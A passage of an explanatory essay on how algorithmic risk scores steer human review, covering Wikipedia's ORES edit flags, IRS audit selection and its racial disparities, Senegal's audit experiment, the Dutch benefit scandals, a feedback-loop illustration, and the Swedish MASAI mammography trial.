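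The model was useful but far from reliable. The statistics published with the English version cover 19,445 labelled edits, of which 743 were damaging. With a single yes-or-no cut-off, the model caught 412 of the damaging edits (55% recall), and 34% of the edits it flagged were damaging (its precision).

A tool called RCFilters turned the scores into three flags, shown as coloured dots beside the edits. In 2016 the developers described the levels on Wikimedia Phabricator, their public task tracker:

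- **Yellow, "maybe damaging".** Finds most damaging edits, but with many false alarms.
- **Orange, "likely damaging".** Finds about half of them, with medium precision.
- **Red, "very likely damaging".** Finds the most obvious 30%, with high precision.

The thresholds varied between language editions and changed over time. Only orange and red flags appeared by default, and patrollers had to switch on yellow. No flag carried a default decision, so patrollers could ignore it. But they could also filter the list to show only flagged edits, in which case the score determined which edits they saw.

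### The jump at each threshold

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia from January 2019 to March 2020. Halfaker had led the development of ORES. They used a regression discontinuity to compare edits scoring up to 0.03 below each threshold with edits scoring up to 0.03 above it. About 14.2 million edits fell within that range of the yellow threshold, 2.3 million near the orange one and 395,000 near the red one. The researchers analysed a weighted sample of these edits. They excluded bot edits and counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

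Patrollers revert more high-scoring edits than low-scoring ones anyway, so the researchers had to separate that gradual rise from any sudden jump. In simplified form, their model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·d + τ·F + c·d·F

where p is the probability of a revert, d is the distance between the edit's score and the threshold, and F is 1 if the edit has the flag and 0 if it doesn't. The terms with b and c capture the gradual rise on each side, and a allows for differences between editions. The jump at the threshold is τ. The table gives the model's approximate results for English Wikipedia.

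| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Chance just above | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (maybe) | 5.7% | 17% | 3.4 |
| Orange (likely) | 25% | 47% | 2.7 |
| Red (very likely) | 73% | 80% | 1.5 |

These are large differences between edits of almost the same quality. In a 2026 post on the blog copyrighteous, which has the same title as the paper, Hill explains that the flag makes an edit easier to notice and makes it look more suspicious. The flag therefore changes both which edits patrollers examine and what they decide about them. The study can't separate these effects because it measures only reverts, so it can't show when a patroller examined an edit and left it alone.

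The red flag made the least difference, in both percentage points and odds. Patrollers were already reverting nearly three-quarters of the edits just below that threshold, so the flag could prompt few additional reverts. Those edits also already qualified for an orange flag, so crossing the threshold only changed the colour. Near the yellow threshold, most edits were harmless, and patrollers who checked them would usually have had no reason to revert them. In the middle range, patrollers were still missing many damaging edits, so a flag could make the most difference there.

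Even so, about a quarter of the edits that would otherwise have survived were reverted because of the red flag. Some of these reverts may not reflect human judgement, because bots on some editions automatically reverted edits that crossed the red threshold.

### What happened to edits below the line

The jump doesn't show how many extra reverts the flags produced overall. Patrollers have limited time, so some of the attention given to flagged edits may have come from edits just below the threshold, which would then be displaced cases. The study would report the same 22-point jump whether or not this happened. If patrollers would have reverted 35% of edits near the orange threshold without flags, the flags added 12 points above the line and took away 10 below it, so the total hardly changed. If they would have reverted 25%, the flags added 22 points above the line, and edits below it lost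 no scrutiny.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES arrived, but reverts varied too much over time to allow it. Their estimates apply only to edits with scores near the thresholds. Using three thresholds covers more of the score range, but still leaves out edits with very low scores, which a patroller using the filter might never look at.

They question whether a moderation tool should use thresholds at all, because arbitrary cut-offs make the sanctions equally arbitrary. They see some promise in Huggle's sorted list, which avoids a sudden jump between edits with similar scores, although edits too far down the list may still go unchecked.

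### Who came under more scrutiny

People can edit Wikipedia without an account. An unregistered editor appears in the list as an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and patrollers tend to be suspicious of these editors. One guide to Wikipedia advises volunteers to "consider the source" when judging whether an edit is vandalism. Unregistered editors cause more trouble on average, but patrollers who concentrate on them may wrongly revert good edits and miss damage by people with accounts.

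The list also shows whether a registered editor has created a profile page. If not, the name appears in red, which often means the person is new. TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimated the effect of the flags separately for each group.

| Flag and type of editor | Reverts just below the threshold | Reverts just above |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
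| Orange, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow, registered without a profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow, registered with a profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the orange threshold, the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors shrank from 18 points to about 6, and at the yellow threshold it shrank from 9 to 5. Reverts rose for both groups, but more for registered editors. The researchers think patrollers were already watching unregistered editors, so the flag mostly alerted them to damage by people they would otherwise have trusted. At the red threshold, the flag instead had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, who made 94% of the edits there.

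The narrowing is more surprising because ORES itself greatly overestimated the chance that unregistered editors' edits were damaging. A biased score can still make decisions less unequal if the people using it were relying on something more biased. But the bias means that, at the same score, an unregistered editor's edit was less likely to be damaging than a registered editor's. If patrollers reverted the two at equal rates, they would still be treating the unregistered editor more harshly.

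Below the yellow threshold, patrollers reverted registered editors with and without profile pages at nearly the same rate. Above it, they reverted those without pages almost 11 percentage points more often. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that editors without pages may not have faced much extra suspicion before flagging, or that a flag can replace one sign of status while reinforcing another. A patroller who sees a yellow or orange dot beside a red name, which marks an editor without a page, may feel there are two reasons to revert. The study detected no difference at the two higher thresholds, but it had few edits there by people with profile pages.

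Taken together, the two comparisons are less encouraging. At the yellow threshold, the flag raised reverts by about 12 points for registered editors without a user page and by 3 for those with one. The extra scrutiny of registered editors therefore fell mainly on those who looked new, and much less on the established editors whom patrollers had supposedly trusted too much.

That could harm Wikipedia, because even a correct revert can drive away a future contributor. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that many yellow-flagged edits come from well-meaning newcomers. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a paper on detecting vandalism in Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata, cites research finding that reverts affect whether newcomers stay. Halfaker and Geiger link a long decline in the number of editors to quality controls that put speed ahead of welcoming people.

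### Did other editors restore the flagged edits?

There is no record of which of the millions of edits were good, so the researchers measured how often someone other than the edit's author or the patroller undid a revert. If flags were causing patrollers to remove good edits by mistake, these reversals should have become more common.

Among reverts of unregistered editors, the share that a third person undid fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the orange threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the red one. The yellow flag had no clear effect on this share, and none of the flags had a clear effect on it for registered editors without profile pages.

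About a third of the reverts of unregistered editors just above the orange threshold happened only because of the flag. If most of those extra reverts had been mistakes, other editors would probably have undone more of them, so the small decrease suggests that most were not. It is weaker evidence that the decisions were right, because someone has to notice a bad revert before disputing it, and few people may be watching an obscure article or a newcomer's first contribution. A third editor who sees the same flag may also give the patroller the benefit of the doubt.

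The study didn't measure whether articles improved or whether readers saw less vandalism. Halfaker and Geiger report that when Wikipedia's automated patrolling systems have broken down, volunteers have had more work and readers have been more likely to see vandalism. This suggests that automation as a whole helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the coloured flags.

### A second study found much smaller effects

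Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same design to 17 of the 23 editions, using 4 million edits from 2019 and 2020 and the same range of 0.03 around each threshold. They also found that flags increased reverts, but much less than in the first study. The red flag raised the chance of a revert by about 3 percentage points. The orange and yellow flags multiplied the odds of a revert by 1.03 and 1.02, compared with 2.7 and 3.4 there.

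In a 2026 post, Hill says this paper "replicated much of our work", which is fair for the direction of the overall effect but not for its size. The difference in size is hard to explain because the data overlap so much. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs to find the exact threshold in force at the time of each edit, and even slightly wrong thresholds would make a sharp jump look like a gentle slope. Wang and Zhu's estimates might be smaller because their thresholds were less exact, but this is a guess. On the other hand, a very large effect from the yellow flag is odd, since most patrollers would have had to switch it on. The first study's figures are best treated as the high end of a wide range.

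Wang and Zhu also found that the effect depended on the size of the edition. In small editions, with fewer than 100,000 edits a month, the yellow flag raised reverts by about 2.4 points and the red flag had no detectable effect. In large editions, with more than 500,000, the yellow flag had almost no effect and the red flag raised reverts by about 3.6 points. They think that patrollers in large communities concentrate on removing the worst vandalism quickly, while those in small ones have time to look at anything doubtful.

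The yellow flag raised reverts by about half a point on articles that few people had recently been editing, but had little or no detectable effect on busier articles. This is what one would expect if a flag helps mainly by getting someone to check an edit that would otherwise go unchecked.

Wang and Zhu only partly confirmed the finding about unregistered editors. The yellow flag did affect registered editors more, but they found no significant difference for the other two flags. The yellow flag narrowed the gap between the two groups in small Wikipedia editions, widened it in medium-sized ones and left it unchanged in large ones.

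### What replaced ORES

In 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation moved the ORES models to a new system called Lift Wing. That September, the engineer Luca Toscano wrote on Wikimedia's technical mailing list that the old models for detecting damaging edits were still available, but that the team had stopped developing them and had never retrained most of them. Each language needed its own model, and after years of work only about 33 of some 330 wikis had one.

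The team now favours "revert risk" models, which estimate how likely an edit is to need reverting. One version, which works in any language, joined the older filters in 2024, according to MediaWiki's *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, the developers settled on a single initial threshold of 0.95 instead of three levels. Some newer models rely less on who made the edit and more on what it changed, which can make them fairer to anonymous users, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*.

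Halfaker objected on the mailing list that a revert is a poor sign of damage, and said preliminary results showed that the new model was significantly worse than the old ones for patrolling English Wikipedia. In the threshold studies, an edit just above an old threshold was also more likely to be reverted than an equally good edit just below it, so a model trained on those reverts may partly be learning where the old flags appeared.

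Some Wikipedia communities also use a tool called Automoderator, which automatically reverts edits whose revert-risk score is above a threshold the community chooses. Chris Albon of the Wikimedia Foundation recalls that Turkish Wikipedia set its threshold at about 0.985, and says the aim is to spare volunteers from cleaning up things like swear words. Nobody reviews an edit before the tool reverts it, though people can restore it afterwards.

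No published study appears to have measured how the revert-risk filter changes patrollers' decisions. Its developers plan to extend it to Wikipedias that never had the ORES damaging models. They predict on Wikimedia Phabricator that moderators of those Wikipedias will patrol more edits, but they have not yet posted a result there.

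## Tax audits and benefit-fraud checks

Tax offices seldom learn whether a return was honest unless they audit it, which makes selective labels a serious problem for them. The United States partly remedies this by auditing a small random sample of returns as well as the suspicious ones. Senegal tested whether an algorithm could choose audits better than its inspectors. In the Netherlands, officials checked childcare-benefit applications that had high risk scores, but they weren't told why the scores were high.

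### How the IRS picks returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, audited about 780,000 of the 148 million individual returns for 2014, or roughly one in 190. In most audits, an examiner writes to the taxpayer to ask for documents. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the agency generally disallows the item in question.

The IRS selects returns for audit in many ways and keeps the details secret so that taxpayers can't game them. A long-standing risk score, the Discriminant Function, estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed by a significant amount. Returns with high scores are more likely to be audited. In some programmes, examiners then look through the selected returns for the problems most worth auditing.

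People who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers, mostly face a different system. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that a programme called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited returns that claimed this credit in 2014. The programme combines fixed rules with risk scores and draws on birth and child-custody records. No examiner reviews its selections before the audit begins, so the score directly affects which returns are audited. About two-thirds of audits of credit claimants start before the agency pays the refund, which it typically freezes until the audit is over. The credit was worth up to $6,143 to a family in 2014, so the wait can cause serious hardship.

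The IRS also audits roughly 15,000 returns a year that it picks at random within groups defined by income and credits. Examiners check these almost line by line. The agency uses the results to estimate the total tax Americans underpay, which it put at $441 billion a year in a 2019 report. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency also trains the Discriminant Function on these random audits, not the targeted ones. So if auditors target restaurants on a hunch one year, that choice doesn't raise restaurants' scores the next.

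Random audits also find evasion that a targeted score would miss. Elzayn and colleagues pooled nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. Among people claiming the earned income credit, the largest underpayments came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared poor enough to qualify. A score designed to find wrongly claimed credits gives these people low priority, because the credit is only a small part of what they owe.

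### Audit rates for Black and other taxpayers

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it. For each return they calculated the probability that the main filer was Black, using the formula

P(Black | name, area) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black) × P(Black)

where the area is a block of about 600 to 3,000 people. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, names and neighbourhoods are unrelated. That isn't quite true, but the main results barely changed when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

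The researchers used each taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black to calculate audit rates by race in two ways. The first method counts a taxpayer with an 80% probability as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. It understates the gap because, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates across all the probabilities and reads off the values at 0% and 100%. It overstates the gap because, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. The researchers confirmed both errors using about 2.5 million taxpayers they matched to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

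On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. On the higher estimate, the ratio was 4.7. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the earned income credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than most taxpayers, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown. Most of the gap arose among claimants, where the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. The gap was largest for unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than 4 percentage points.

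The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by a similar amount. Black claimants tended to have larger underpayments, but that alone does not explain why they were audited more. Only the random audits made this comparison possible, because they show how much tax people underpaid whether or not the agency suspected them.

### Which mistakes the score looks for

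To find out where the gap came from, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing claimants. They kept the audit rate at 1.45%, so each return a new rule added displaced another. Two of the rules rank returns by what an audit would find. The IRS could never use these rules, but they show what perfect prediction would do. The table uses the lower estimate of the racial gap.

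| Claimants the IRS audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Those it chose for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on which underpayments are counted. Wrongly claimed credits usually involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, and random audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers suggest that family circumstances explain part of this difference. For example, someone who lives with and supports an unmarried partner's child can't claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Non-Black claimants more often had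 large amounts of hidden business income.

A risk score can also be built to predict either whether someone underpaid or how much. Say a waiter's return has a 90% chance of a $1,000 underpayment and a builder's has a 30% chance of a $20,000 underpayment. A score that predicts whether there is an underpayment ranks the waiter higher, while one that predicts the amount ranks the builder higher, because the expected underpayment is $6,000 for the builder and $900 for the waiter. This choice affects which income groups the agency audits. In simulations by Henderson and colleagues, the methods that found more money also selected people with higher incomes.

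Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the racial gap depended much on whether a model predicted the chance of a credit overclaim or its size in dollars. Their two predictive rules in the table look almost equally good if judged by precision alone, since roughly 90% of the returns each rule selected had some underpayment. But the average underpayment was $10,164 under the rule that counted every kind of underpayment and $5,952 under the rule that counted only overclaimed credits.

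Cost may partly explain the focus on credits. An audit of a claimant with a substantial business costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the IRS counted every kind of underpayment, the share of audits involving such businesses would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost per audit would rise nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the agency would need more experienced examiners and would probably have to do fewer audits until it had them.

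Some of the gap comes from errors in prediction. Even a perfect search for overclaimed credits would audit Black claimants more often, but by about 1.1 percentage points instead of the actual 2.0. Birth records are one likely source of error, because the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's name. This makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a man is entitled to claim his own child.

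The researchers weren't allowed to publish how the real selection system works, so these results come from their own models. The model that predicts credit overclaims produces nearly the same gap as the IRS did, using much the same information, and according to government documents, the Dependent Database checks for this kind of error. Both facts are good evidence for the explanation. Training a score on random audits corrects for who was audited in the past, but it can't determine which kind of underpayment the agency should pursue.

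### How the agency responded

The IRS accepted the study's main finding. Werfel, then its commissioner, wrote in *Commissioner Werfel letter on audit disparity issues* that internal work had validated the general results. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), describes several changes the agency then made. In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model for returns claiming the earned income tax credit. It also planned two pilots, one of a machine-learning model that could replace the existing rules and one that looks for false business expenses, in line with what Elzayn and colleagues had found.

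The number of audits changed the most. The division that handles most audits of credit claimants started 183,607 of them in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107 over the same period.

Auditing fewer claimants should narrow the overall racial gap, because most of the gap arose from audits of claimants. But halving the number of these audits doesn't make selection among claimants more equal. If the audit rate fell from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants, Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

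The IRS had also been taking a fixed number of cases from some streams of returns, even though the mix changed during the filing season because early filers differ from late filers. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says the agency now adjusts its selection as returns come in and takes the most productive cases.

It is unclear whether any of this made selection fairer. TIGTA had no results from either pilot when it reported in May 2025, and it criticised the IRS for not setting measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. GAO, Congress's audit office, had also found in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that the IRS's regular reviews of its automated selection didn't consider unintended bias in the data and assumptions.

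Since then the IRS has lost much of its review capacity. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*), and hiring in 2026 left staff numbers mostly unchanged. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year. The agency's leaders hope AI will make up for some of the lost staff. A September report found hundreds of uses of AI at the IRS, some of which the agency had not yet assessed for risk (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

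### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

In Senegal, tax inspectors have traditionally used their own judgement to choose which firms to audit. They can draw on local knowledge this way, but they can also spare a friend or pick a firm that might pay a bribe. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the national tax administration in which inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half.

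People could see how the score worked, and its data came from newly digitised records. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists tax returns, customs records, government payments to firms, and reports from firms' customers and suppliers. With records like these, a tax office can spot a firm that declares lower sales than its customers report buying from it.

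The inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit the algorithm had chosen than one they had chosen themselves. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' own selections, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The inspectors' reluctance may explain part of the shortfall, because an audit that never happens detects nothing. Suppose they completed 80% of the audits on their own list and 63% of those on the algorithm's. If completed audits from both lists found equal amounts on average, the algorithm's list would yield about 21% less in total. For the same 17-point gap to explain the full 47% shortfall, inspectors would have had to complete only about 36% of their own list. If they completed more than that, the algorithm's completed audits must also have found less on average.

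The reason inspectors completed a smaller share of the audits selected by the algorithm is harder to establish. They may have known that a firm had closed or had little worth finding, or they may have disliked being told whom to audit. Brockmeyer wrote in an earlier summary that observable differences between the selected firms can't explain the lower completion rate, so both explanations remain possible. Bachas and colleagues think the overall results are consistent with skilled inspectors, a complex task and limited data. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

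The size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain because estimates vary widely between versions of the study. Brockmeyer reports in a summary that the two lists detected similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. Another version by Bachas and colleagues, from 2025, puts the algorithm's shortfall at 89% instead of 47%. The shortfall in completion rate is more consistent, at 17 or 18 points in both 2025 versions.

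Algorithms have done better at other tax tasks. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied property tax, also in Senegal. They found an algorithm promising because officials had limited knowledge and taxpayers who owed the tax didn't mind whether an algorithm made the decision. IGC's *Intelligent taxation* reports that in Italy, replacing the least productive 10% of audits with audits chosen by an algorithm raised detected evasion by 38%. That is a much easier test than Senegal's, because the algorithm only had to improve on the weakest human choices.

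### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Parents in the Netherlands can receive a benefit towards the cost of childcare, which the tax administration pays in advance. From 2013, its benefits office used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Until 2018, its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

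According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch official who checked a high-scoring application wasn't told why the score was high. The official therefore couldn't tell whether the score reflected something odd in the application or just the applicant's nationality. Screeners at the Allegheny hotline didn't know exactly how their tool worked either, but they formed a view of the family before they saw its score. The Dutch official started with an unexplained suspicion, so had no specific concern to investigate and rule out.

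The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the wider treatment of parents, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Officials had demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, and had treated many of them as fraudsters. The government resigned in January 2021.

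The model doesn't explain the whole scandal. Many families came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency, and the repayment rule was ruinous regardless of how officials had selected a family. The findings about nationality show that the score used an improper criterion to select people for checks, but not how many parents would have avoided a check without that criterion.

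### Home visits to students

The Dutch agency that pays student grants, DUO, used a simpler tool. Students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who claimed it while living at home. From 2012 it gave students a risk score based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents scored higher. Staff then chose students from the high-risk group, and inspectors visited their homes.

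The score didn't use nationality or ethnic background, but the consultancy PwC, commissioned by the government to investigate, found in 2024 that the checks had fallen disproportionately on students with a migration background. The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. A rule about distance can have this effect if people in some communities more often live near their relatives. The government later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

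Staff chose whom to visit from the high-risk group, so replacing the score wouldn't necessarily have made the visits fair. They might, for example, have treated a student's registration at an uncle's address as a sign of fraud. They could also have removed students the score had wrongly flagged, as an override should. An agency can tell which of these happened only if it records who was in the pool at each step.

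Journalists and lawyers did much to expose both Dutch systems. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pattern in 40 campaigns against algorithms. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, most of which were already in use, usually after criticism from outside. One reason may be that an agency's own records can make a skewed selection look successful.

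### How a score can confirm itself

A hypothetical benefits office pays 10,000 claims in the north of a city and 10,000 in the south. In each area, 5% of claims contain a serious error. Staff can review 1,000 claims a year.

1. In the first year, out of habit, staff review 700 northern claims and 300 southern ones, which they pick at random within each area. They find 35 errors in the north and 15 in the south.
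2. Analysts use these results to train a score. They label the 50 claims as errors and all the others as correct, including the 19,000 that nobody reviewed. In the training data, the error rate is 0.35% in the north and 0.15% in the south.
3. The score therefore gives a northern claim more than twice the risk of a southern one.
4. In the second year, staff review the 1,000 claims with the highest scores, all of them northern. They find 50 errors in the north and none in the south, where nobody looked.
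5. Analysts add the new results and retrain the score. The records now hold 85 northern errors and 15 southern ones, so the next score rates northern claims as nearly six times as risky.

The office checks only claims from the north, although people there make no more errors than people in the south. Its performance figures wouldn't show this problem, because precision, the share of reviewed claims with errors, was 5% in both years. If the southern error rate then doubled to 10%, the office would still find 50 errors a year, when it could find 100 by checking the same number of claims in the south.

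Dividing errors by the number of claims reviewed avoids the mistake in step 2 and gives the correct rate of 5% for both areas. But this works only while staff still review typical southern claims, and they review none after the second year. It also fails if staff examine northern claims more thoroughly, because they would then find more errors per review in the north even if the true rates were equal.

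The Dutch childcare model was open to this kind of loop because it learned from applications that officials had already judged. But the official findings concern its use of nationality and don't establish how much a loop contributed. The US Discriminant Function is better protected because the IRS trains it on random audits.

### What random reviews cost

The benefits office could break the loop by choosing 100 of its 1,000 reviews at random from all claims. About 50 would come from each area every year, whatever the score predicted. If the southern error rate had doubled to 10%, these reviews would find about five errors a year in the south and two or three in the north. After one year, the office couldn't tell that difference from chance, and even after five years it would only just be statistically significant. An office that wants to correct its score faster therefore needs to choose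 a larger share of its reviews at random.

Random reviews take the place of reviews of high-scoring cases, which would probably have found more serious cases. The agency in the first section reviewed 500 high-scoring cases a year and found 120 serious ones. If it used 50 of those reviews for random cases, it would miss about 12 of the serious cases it now finds and find one other, a net loss of about 9%. The random reviews would also let it begin to estimate how many serious cases it was missing.

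Henderson and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulation, treating the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year, a model selected 600 returns from more than 10,000, received only the results of those audits, and retrained. In the first two years, the selection was random to provide initial training data.

| Selection method | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimating total underpayment | Audits that found less than $200 |
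|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, with a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Adding the random share reduced the money found by about 5%, a difference small enough to be chance, and cut the error in the estimate of total underpayment by more than half. In this test, learning only from chosen cases made the estimate less accurate but didn't reduce the money collected. Choosing only the highest predictions didn't limit the model to a narrow group of taxpayers, contrary to what the example of the two areas might suggest. The researchers think that the model's mistakes and yearly changes in the returns kept its sample varied. They warn that this might not happen with a larger population and more audits.

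The researchers also designed a compromise, in which risky returns have a higher chance of selection but every return has some known chance. A return with a one-in-50 chance then stands in for 50 returns. In simplified form, the average underpayment is

(1/N) × Σ (rᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of returns, rᵢ is the underpayment found on an audited return, pᵢ is the chance it had of being selected, and the sum covers only the audited returns. This estimate is right on average however strongly the selection favours risky returns. But it is less precise, since a single surprising result on a return with a small chance of selection counts for a great deal. One version found $40.5 million, over three times as much as random selection, but its estimates varied by about 25% around the true figure, compared with 15% for a fully random sample of the same size.

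Random audits also burden taxpayers. More than half of those in the simulation turned up less than $200, and real random audits are unusually thorough, so many honest people go through a long examination to improve statistics. Only about one taxpayer in 10,000 gets a random audit each year, but critics have objected to the burden, and the IRS has been doing fewer of these audits.

Elzayn and colleagues note that even line-by-line random audits miss some evasion, mainly among people with the highest incomes. A score trained on these audits will still underestimate those taxpayers' risk, and choosing more of them at random won't help until examiners get better at detecting their evasion.

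## Breast X-rays and suicide risk in medical care

Cancers that radiologists miss in breast screening often grow until a doctor diagnoses them, so researchers can count many of the cancers that a new screening procedure failed to catch. A tax office, by contrast, may never find out about a dishonest return that it didn't audit. A large Swedish trial counted such cancers when a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's X-ray. The American health service for veterans uses a risk score to add human review, asking clinicians to take a fresh look at the one patient in a thousand with the highest estimated risk of suicide.

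### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening X-ray. If they find something suspicious, the clinic calls the woman back for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads nearly 2,300 X-rays for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

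The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each X-ray a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, so the score determined only whether an X-ray received a second reading.

The software also assisted the radiologists. They could see every X-ray's score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they first read the images unaided and then saw marks on suspicious areas. For the highest-scoring X-rays, about 1% of the total, radiologists were to call the woman back unless the suspicion was obviously false. The same radiologists read X-rays from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

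### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the full trial found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which added interval cancers, those that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

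| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interim analysis, of about 80,000 women, had already found that readings fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues calculated that this would save one radiologist, reading 50 X-rays an hour, 4.6 months of work.

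Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial mainly tested whether dropping most second readings would raise interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly ruled out an increase that large.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. AI-supported reading found 76 more than standard reading, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. The published rates imply about 82 of these interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Random assignment should have put roughly the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the extra cancers were probably growing slowly enough that standard reading would have caught them at a later screening. Others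 might never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to needless treatment.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, a stage at which treatment tends to work best. The AI group also had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. In situ cancers carry the greatest risk of needless treatment, but about half of the increase was in the high-grade type, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. If the software mostly found cancers early, fewer should appear in the AI group at later screenings.

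### Routing or assistance

The interim results show how unevenly the score divided the cancers.

| Score | X-rays | Radiologists per X-ray | Cancers found | X-rays per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The software mainly saved the second reader's time, since 92% of the women in the AI group had one reading instead of two. Nobody routinely got a third. Removing readings can't directly find more cancers, so the gain in detection probably came from the software's assistance, or from radiologists reading differently once they knew the score. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed another group of women, whose X-rays the software routed in the same way but whose radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

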